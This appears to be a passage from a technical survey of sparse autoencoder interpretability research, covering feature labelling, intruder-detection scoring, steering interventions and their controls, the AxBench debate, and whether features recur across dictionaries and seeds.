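He and colleagues use activations to improve labels as well as to score them. They train a language model, SAEExplainer, to write a label for a feature when the feature's decoder direction is added to the model's own activations. SAEExplainer first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes four texts to fit each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the best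 of the clearly weaker candidates, which often sounds plausible. Training on these pairs teaches SAEExplainer to prefer labels whose texts activate the feature. He and colleagues repeat the process once.

He and colleagues mainly measure the share of new texts, written from the label, that reach more than half of the feature's recorded maximum activation. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer's labels scored 46.1 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 38.9 for GPT-5's and 40.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. SAEExplainer's training rewards something very similar to this measure. The measure also doesn't penalise narrow labels, so "volcanic eruptions" would score very well for a feature that responds to all kinds of outbursts. He and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the strongest activation makes labels capture less of a feature's broader meaning. Another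 of their measures compares texts that should activate the feature with texts that should not, but the second group is meant to be completely unrelated to the label. It therefore provides little evidence of whether the label distinguishes texts that activate the feature from similar texts that don't.

In a human test of SAEExplainer, three people used a feature's label to choose which of two similar texts activated the feature. They were right for an average of 43.67 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels, compared with 25 expected by guessing. The improvement over the default labels is large, but 50 features are too few to establish an advantage over Claude's labels.

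In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to label features from their decoder directions alone, with no feedback from activations. They trained it on 48,000 features with filtered Neuronpedia labels, then had it label new ones. A judge found that its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3 per cent of features in a broad test set, 56.1 per cent in a more strictly filtered one, and 80.5 per cent in a set of features that the SAE's training prioritises. Without the labelling training, agreement was 1 to 3 per cent. The trained model also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer, with agreement of 56.5 to 65.9 per cent, so labelling a new dictionary might not require running the original model on millions of tokens again.

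Meng and colleagues point out that a label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. For one feature, the existing label was about lasting and eternal states, while their model's label was "forever", the token on which the feature was most active in every example. Their model's labels still need testing on texts, because its input is only the decoder direction, and the encoder determines when a feature is active. Researchers can also write labels from a feature's effect on the output, which requires interventions.

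### Scoring a feature without a label

A low label score may mean that the feature responds to nothing coherent, or only that the label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses intruder detection to separate these possibilities. A person or a language model sees five short texts with highlighted tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. The score is how often the evaluator finds the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

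Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of the small model SmolLM2 135M and found the intruder 65 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, which supports using a language model for larger samples. A method that needs less compute, comparing the texts with a small embedding model, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

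Intruder detection may also have shortcuts. The intruder's highlights are on random tokens, so an evaluator might identify it just by its scattered highlights when those in the other texts are next to each other. Chen's study did not cover this task.

The method also shows how a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it is active. Human accuracy rose to 78 per cent for texts from the strongest activation bands. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different band. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak example among four of the strongest 51 per cent of the time, so for many features the weak examples look different from the strong ones. It did no better than chance when most of the examples were weak. A label for such a feature needs to specify the activation strengths at which it holds, and a detector that uses the feature needs a threshold set to match.

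## Testing what happens when a feature or direction is changed

Researchers can know exactly when a feature is active without knowing how it affects the model's output. To test its effect, they change the activation and compare the output with what the model writes without the intervention. Choosing the comparison is harder than intervening, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction alters the output.

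### Adding, removing and replacing

Amplification makes a feature or direction stronger. The steering equation does this by adding the same vector at every token, whether or not the feature is already active there. Clamping instead holds the feature at a chosen strength $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a feature in the SAE's code, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything then cancels except the change in that one feature:

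$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

If the feature has a strength of 40 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping it at 100 adds $60\,d_f$ to the first activation and $100\,d_f$ to the second.

Removing a feature means clamping its activation to zero. For a concept direction $d$ of length 1, the equivalent is to subtract the projection of the model's activation $h$ onto $d$, $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removes features from the SAE's reconstruction, so it compares the result with a run on the full reconstruction. A comparison with a run on the original activation would also attribute the SAE's reconstruction error to the feature.

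Many researchers also speak of suppressing a feature when they add a negative multiple of its direction, which can change the activation far more than removing the feature would. Removing a feature with a strength of 10 moves the activation by 10 units, while steering at −500 moves it by 500, to a point that removal would never produce. If the model's output gets worse after such a large change, that is poor evidence that the model depended on the feature.

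Replacement swaps one value for another, as Makelov and colleagues did with Mary and Alice. The RAVEL benchmark, which Hoang and colleagues use, applies this to facts about cities. The model reads "The city of Paris is located in the country of", and researchers replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from the same sentence about Tokyo. The swap succeeds if the model answers "Japan" but still gives Paris's other attributes, such as its language and continent. Replacement is the most demanding of the three interventions because it specifies what should stay the same as well as what should change.

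### What to compare the result with

A matched random control adds a random direction of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given activation. Adding one of length $c$ to an activation of length $n$ therefore changes the activation's length by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (c/n)^2}$$

and leaves it with a cosine to the original of about 1 divided by that factor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured both quantities in Qwen3-1.7B. At a strength of −1000, a single feature's direction changed the length by a factor of 1.57 and left a cosine of 0.64, which is what the formula gives when $c$ is about 1.2 times $n$. The added vector was longer than the activation it was supposed to adjust. Random directions at the same strength gave almost identical values and were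 far from harmless, since the vocabulary of the answers became about a third less varied. A feature therefore has to do something that random directions of the same size do not do. Beating the unsteered model is not enough.

Testing a feature at one strength is rarely enough. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction, whichever method supplied the vector. At the earlier layers, it first increased and then reduced how much of the concept appeared. An effective feature can therefore seem to do nothing when steered too weakly, or to damage the output when steered too strongly. Comparing features at the same coefficient is also unfair, because the same coefficient can disturb the model by different amounts. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and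 colleagues (2025) choose strengths that change the model's next-word probabilities by equal amounts, measured by KL divergence.

Researchers also need to steer the model during unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, and check that the text remains fluent. They can also compare steering with a prompt that asks for the behaviour. If the prompt works better, that weakens the case for using the direction to control the model, even if the direction does affect the output.

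### Features that detect and features that promote

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, the activating text and the generated text suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating text would miss the connection to war.

They compare three ways of describing a feature. The usual method shows a language model the texts on which the feature is most active. Their vocabulary projection instead passes the decoder direction $d_f$ straight to the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to score possible next words:

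$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_f)$$

The highest entries of $w$ correspond to the words that the direction promotes most. Computing $w$ takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out the effect of the layers in between. The other method, token change, clamps the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the words whose scores change most on average.

To test a description against the input, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. To test it against the output, they steer with the feature and with two random features, and a judge picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts usually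 did better than those from other methods on the input test but worse on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined the methods did best overall. The input test is lenient because the neutral sentences aren't chosen to be easily confused with the activating ones, and any difference between the means in the right direction is enough to pass.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the input, from "output features", which have an understandable effect on the output. The paper gives every feature an input score and an output score, and features rarely score high on both. This helps explain why the agents in SAEScientist-Bench, which could only measure activations, chose features that were good detectors but steered poorly. The output score, which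 measures how a feature's direction shifts the model's predictions, is now commonly used to filter features for steering.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built DAFI, an AI agent that proposes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests all three proposals and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. Its input test is stricter than that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues because it includes closely related texts that should leave the feature inactive. To test the output, the agent changes the feature's strength in a text that activates it and records which next words become more or less likely.

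Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and both descriptions passed for 215 of them. Only 29.3 per cent of the 215 responded to and promoted the same concept, such as a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7 per cent, the two concepts were different but related. One feature responds to tourism and promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia, and another responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel". In the remaining 7 per cent, the two concepts had no evident connection. For example, one feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

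Many of the related pairs are to be expected in a network trained to predict the next word. Text about tourism often goes on to name destinations, so a feature that detects the topic is most useful if it promotes their names. The exact shares depend on how one separates the same meaning from a related one. Liu and colleagues did this with the help of a language model and reviewed the results themselves. DAFI's descriptions scored 66.7 per cent on the output test, compared with 27.8 per cent for token change, but DAFI had used the same test to revise its descriptions.

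### Effects that depend on the context

An output description assumes that a feature has roughly the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing how the scores of all possible next words changed. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

They expected a difference between two roles, which they name after programming terms. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the model sees a random sequence of words followed by "enlarged", then later sees the sequence again and has to write "enlarged". A feature that helps with copying would promote "enlarged" in this prompt and a different word in the next.

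Suppose removing such a feature lowers the correct word's score by 2 in each of 32 prompts, and the correct word is different in every prompt. The feature matters in every prompt, but its effects on any two prompts have a cosine of 0. Averaged over all the prompts, each of these words' scores falls by only about 0.06. Token change averages over prompts in this way, so it would show almost no effect to describe.

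Few features of either kind had one consistent effect. The value-like features more often had effects confined to a few directions, usually more than one, while the pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects. Part of this contrast comes from the tasks, because copying random words guarantees that the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues also selected the two groups differently. They chose the value-like features by how well swapping them changed the country, and the pointer-like features by how regularly they were active during a task. More generally, a feature can have a clear label and a real effect in every context without giving researchers a vector that reliably pushes the output one way.

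### AxBench and the reply to it

The usefulness of SAE features for steering came into dispute in January 2025, when Wu and colleagues released the AxBench benchmark. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was Neuronpedia's label for an SAE feature, and the SAE method used that feature. The competing methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept.

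For the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the same combination of concept, relevance and fluency that Scherbakov and colleagues later used. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. These are averages over the four layers:

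| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on outputs | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. The best steering vector came from ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed to train one direction for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means narrowly beat the labelled SAE feature, scoring higher for 58.7 per cent of concepts when ties are counted as half.

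In the two SAE rows, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering got slightly worse when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered poorly. The vector trained directly on outputs came last at steering, even though its training should have given it an advantage. Scoring well on the objective used to find a vector evidently does not guarantee good steering.

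The comparison also depends on how accurate the feature labels are. If a label is wrong, the other methods still learn the concept it names from examples, while the SAE method uses a feature that may represent something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor performance.

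Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, published in May 2026, starts from this weakness. Instead of taking the labels as given, they searched for features that match the tags people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports post. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and scored each match by

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,t}{2\,t + 999\,f + (1 - t)}$$

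where $t$ is the share of tagged posts in which the feature is present and $f$ the share of untagged ones. The factor of 999 treats every tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand. A feature present in 60 per cent of tagged posts and 0.1 per cent of the others scores 0.46, whereas one present in 90 per cent and 1 per cent scores only 0.15. They then dropped tags with few posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

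| | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Neuronpedia labels | Stack Exchange tags |
| Feature | The one that has the label | Chosen together with the tag |
| Dictionaries | The less sparse ones that Neuronpedia had labelled | 131,000 features, about 10 active per token |
| Intervention | Adding the direction | Clamping the feature |
| Strengths | 14, tested on 10 instructions | 20, tested on 20 instructions |
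| Scoring | Harmonic mean of three ratings | The same |

Features from several of the forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before, so a more lenient judge does not fully explain the new scores. But prompting also did better on the new concepts and remained ahead of the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but this is true only of the weaker baselines, whose scores they took from AxBench.

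Those scores were measured on different concepts. If tags like "baseball" are easier to write about than Neuronpedia's labels, as the improvement in prompting suggests, then LoRA and difference-in-means would probably have improved too. Running them on the same tags would show whether they do. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose a strength for each concept. If that is right, how the strengths were chosen probably explains little of the difference in scores.

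The choice of features had a larger effect. Chosen features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output-score filter and using less sparse SAEs each made only a modest difference. But the same method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B. Some individual ratings are also doubtful. When steered with the "alcohol" feature, the model translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5 out of 2. When steered with the feature for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

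The two papers largely answer different questions. AxBench tests how well one can steer towards a given concept using the feature whose label names it, and finds that this works badly. The reply shows that one can find SAE features whose labels correctly predict their effects if one is free to choose the concepts. AxBench is closer to the situation of someone with a fixed concept from a research paper.

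### Predicting which features will steer

Trying every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for less compute-intensive ways to predict which features will be useful for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found some correlation between a feature's interpretability and its usefulness for steering, mainly in very sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen's results cast doubt on the importance of sparsity.

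The evidence on output scores is also mixed. Liu and colleagues ranked 500 of AxBench's pairs of features and concepts by how promising they looked from DAFI's descriptions. Averaged across different numbers of pairs kept, this ranking gave steering scores 23.2 per cent higher than no selection and 30.5 per cent higher than ranking by output score, so ranking by output score did about 6 per cent worse than no selection. These gains started from an average score of only 0.14, at a layer where prompting had scored 0.73 in AxBench.

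*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the dictionary to predict how strongly a feature must be steered. The study measured the smallest coefficient at which each feature raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Crowded features, whose decoder directions lie close to many others, tended to need smaller coefficients. For 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55. The correlation was weaker at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B (−0.29) and in Llama-3.1-8B (about −0.2), and it disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Crowding predicted the order of the features by required coefficient, but not the coefficients themselves.

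Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which helps if those neighbours promote refusal too. They cannot confirm this from their data, because they tested only refusal and did not measure other effects. Their keyword classifier also detected only 57.5 per cent of refusals. They shuffled the geometric measurements among features but did not steer with matched random directions. Scherbakov and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-8B with random directions also made harmful replies rarer, so this control is particularly important for refusal.

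### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength, which is one cell in a larger grid of possible tests. Their grid varies the strength and compares the single feature with several features together and with random directions. They ran these tests on three small chat models, using questions like "Are you sentient?" and everyday tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

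In Qwen3-1.7B, they examined a feature whose most activating texts were AI self-disclaimers of the form "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying it should have produced more disclaimers. They asked eight questions about the model's identity 12 times at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
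| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, saying it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 it mostly repeated itself in the same voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature at ordinary strengths rather than the general effect of its direction.

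Two other features show why such a curve has to be checked against the answers themselves. For a feature labelled as humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0 at −1000 to 98.6 per cent at +500 and then dipped slightly, as a simple label would predict. For one labelled as metaphysical questions, the share rose a little and then fell to 1.4 per cent at +1000. At that strength, 88.9 per cent of the answers were repeated words or nonsense, so the fall is not good evidence of another change of voice.

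The philosopher is not a fully coherent alternative either. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had no repeated phrases and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The feature also failed the researchers' preset criterion for a change of voice. Only one of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen met that criterion, and the researchers rejected it after reading the text.

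They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, where a similar feature had a similar label. At −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, while the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text was as varied as it was without steering. But if every answer used "we" and 61.1 per cent still contained a disclaimer, the new voice often appeared alongside the disclaimer instead of replacing it. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, since weakening a disclaimer feature should make them rarer, but the label gave no indication of how the model would write instead. The stronger claim, that amplifying a disclaimer feature removes disclaimers, depends on the Qwen feature, where the answers were mostly repetitive.

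### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Suppressing a single feature at −500 left the recipe and the instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at that strength ruined both. The model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, under the heading "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

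Part of the difference is due to size. The three directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has a length of

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

Suppressing all three at −500 is therefore about as strong as suppressing one at −955. The researchers made comparisons at roughly this size and counted the answers that contained the invented codes:

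| Intervention | Answers with codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 |

The codes are clearly specific to these features, since neither random directions nor other sets of three produced them at a similar rate. The evidence that they result from combining features is weaker, because the comparison with the philosophy feature depends on seven answers, six of them to two prompts. The other sets produced loops and fragments in 8 to 54 per cent of answers, compared with 4.2 per cent for the original three.

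In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Suppressing three features together spoiled 20.8 per cent of answers to everyday tasks, while suppressing one at the same coefficient spoiled none. When they made the single-feature change as large as the combined one, it spoiled 12.5 per cent, which is not reliably different from the combined result with 24 answers in each group. Changes of that size in random directions spoiled none of 120 answers. Feature directions therefore do more damage than random ones, but much of the apparent effect of combining features comes from the larger change.

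Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's evidence does not establish their claim that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing with real content. They selected the features for being more active on introspective answers than on everyday tasks, so the features are probably only weakly active when the model writes a recipe. The steering subtracted far more of the features than was present. Setting all three to zero would better test whether the model needs them.

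### Text that passes the fluency checks

The steering-grid study also exposed a problem with the checks. A common type of detector flags a text if it is very short, repeats one word many times in a row, or contains a long run of the same character, so it misses text that repeats whole phrases. For example, "I ponder on the nature of thought and I ponder on the nature of thought" never uses the same word twice in a row, but it has only 8 different words out of 15.

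When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 32 of 36 answers to everyday tasks. The detector flagged none of the answers, but their ratio of different words to all words, a simple measure of diversity, was only 0.35 of the normal level. Every answer also showed recycling by the stricter criterion.

Another common check measures how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model, but it can give broken text a better score. At +1000, where every answer had collapsed into loops, the text was more predictable than at +500, because repetition is easy to predict. A real change of voice makes the text less predictable to the unsteered model, so it scores worse.

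Diversity can also be misleading on its own. With one of the other sets of three features, more than half the answers contained loops or fragments, yet diversity was 1.17 times normal, perhaps because short or scrambled text repeats fewer words. The measures therefore work best together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had no human ratings to calibrate them, so their cut-off for an intact answer is a judgement call.

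### Side effects on other concepts

Steering can change more than the intended concept even when the answers remain fluent. Some spillover is unavoidable unless the directions are at right angles, and in practice it can be large. Blas and colleagues found that their vectors for one personality trait also shifted others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a single feature for talk of AI capabilities in Llama-3.1-8B, and the feature's vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80 per cent of answers about recipes, engines and tyres. These answers were as varied as normal ones, so a fluency check would have missed the problem.

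The findings on crowded features suggest a trade-off between a small steering coefficient and small side effects. Suppose a crowded feature needs a coefficient of 3 and has a cosine of 0.6 with its nearest neighbour, while an isolated feature needs 10 and has a cosine of 0.1. Steering raises the reading on the neighbour by the coefficient times the cosine, which is 1.8 for the crowded feature and 1.0 for the isolated one. The crowded feature has the larger side effect even though it needs the smaller coefficient. If the neighbour contributes to the measured behaviour, the researcher may count that side effect as success.

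Clean edits may also require changing many features at once. Hoang and colleagues searched for as small a set of features as possible that would change a city's country but not its other attributes. The search still selected 2,828 features in one SAE and 12,900 in another, about a fifth of the dictionary. Any single swap involves fewer features, since the set covers many cities and countries, but changing one feature labelled "France" is unlikely to produce the same result.

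To measure side effects, researchers can steer towards each of several concepts in turn and score every answer for all of them. A vector is specific if it changes its own concept much more than the others at a strength that keeps the text coherent. The choice of concepts matters as much as it does for hard negatives. For a refusal vector, leaving politeness and caution unchanged is a much harder test than leaving mentions of the weather unchanged.

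## Whether the same link appears again in another dictionary or model

All the tests so far use a single dictionary or set of vectors. If a researcher finds a good feature for Portuguese text and a colleague trains a second SAE on the same layer, the second dictionary may contain the same feature, a similar one, or neither. If it contains neither, the link depended on the dictionary as well as the model.

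### Two dictionaries for the same activations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input has one colour and one shape. The activation for a blue square is $b + s$. One dictionary has six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them per input. Another has nine, one for each combination, and uses one per input. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. An SAE with room for nine features will tend to learn the combinations because they are sparser, and a search for "blue" will find three features that each cover a third of the blue inputs.

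Dictionaries of the same size and sparsity can differ too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an identity for cases where one feature is active only when another is, as a cat feature might be active only when an animal feature is. If the animal direction $a$ has strength $x$ and the cat direction $c$ has strength $y$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$x\,a + y\,c = (x + \lambda y)\,a + y\,(c - \lambda a)$$

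Let $a = (1, 0)$, $c = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 2$. The first dictionary builds the activation (1, 2) from the animal feature at strength 1 and the cat feature at strength 2. The second has the same animal direction, but its cat direction is (−2, 1):

$$5\,(1,\ 0) + 2\,(-2,\ 1) = (1,\ 2)$$

Each feature is active on exactly the same texts in both dictionaries, so it could have the same label in both, and a penalty on the number of active features does not distinguish the two dictionaries. But the two cat directions have a cosine of only 0.45, and steering with the second also pushes the model away from "animal". Features with the same label can therefore have different steering vectors.

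### Different seeds, widths and amounts of data

The features in an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

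Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features on the output of one MLP in the small model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

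Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations". The label predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.865, but the feature's alignment with its partner in the other run was 0.10. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model has no such feature. Still, features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average.

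The share of links that would fail in a second dictionary may be lower than 58 per cent, because one-to-one matching counts a feature as missing if the other dictionary splits its concept between two features, or if its direction is tilted, like that of the cat feature above. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and others that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. In such cases, linking a concept to the subspace would make more sense than linking it to one feature in it.

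Overlap also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, it fell when the dictionary was larger or more features could be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. Agreement within Gemma Scope may be misleading, because Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

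To compare dictionaries of different widths, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains $2d$, where $d$ is the inserted feature's unit direction. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs this part, adding the feature gives $4d$, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. If the smaller SAE misses it, adding the feature reduces the error from 4 to 0. They ran this test on SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features and on two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Some features from the larger dictionaries raised the error and others reduced it, so the smaller dictionaries were missing information that the activations contain.

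Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues split such features into parts by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. The parts of a feature for Einstein included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A concept linked to one feature in a wide dictionary may therefore correspond to a combination of features in a narrow one, and both links may be correct. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

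Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The usual scores changed fairly little. For one L1-type SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the label score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million. The score for editing facts was 0.657 and 0.641, and accuracy at detecting concepts with a single feature was 0.756 and 0.805. The features themselves changed much more. The next table uses the same matching method as Paulo and Belrose, with the 500-million-token SAE as the reference, for the L1 design and for BatchTopK, which picks the strongest features across a batch of tokens:

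| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | L1, same partner | L1, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. The first measure looks encouraging but may partly reflect how the SAEs were initialized. In two of the study's three example pairs, the partners have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,000 features, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. One of these two pairs had an alignment below 0.2 and different labels. SAEs that also had different seeds would probably match less well.

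### Dictionaries with random parts

The usual scores would mean little if an SAE could do well on them without finding anything real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on synthetic activations with known contents. They created 3,200 true features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

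When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, and the other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, though it, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

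The SAEs mostly found the common features, which explains part of the gap between explained variance and feature recovery. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features produce 50 to 59 per cent of all activity. Their setting also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference in a feature's reading is nearly half the feature's own strength. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about a quarter. The recovery rates are therefore poor estimates for real dictionaries, but they show that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

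The true features of a real model are unknown, so for the second test the team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one random. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | The decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
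| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights, though not the thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best single feature for a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark in which a swap should change a city's country and nothing else. The soft-frozen SAE scored about as well as the trained one on label accuracy (0.88 against 0.90). About 30 per cent of the features with a frozen encoder had label scores above 0.7.

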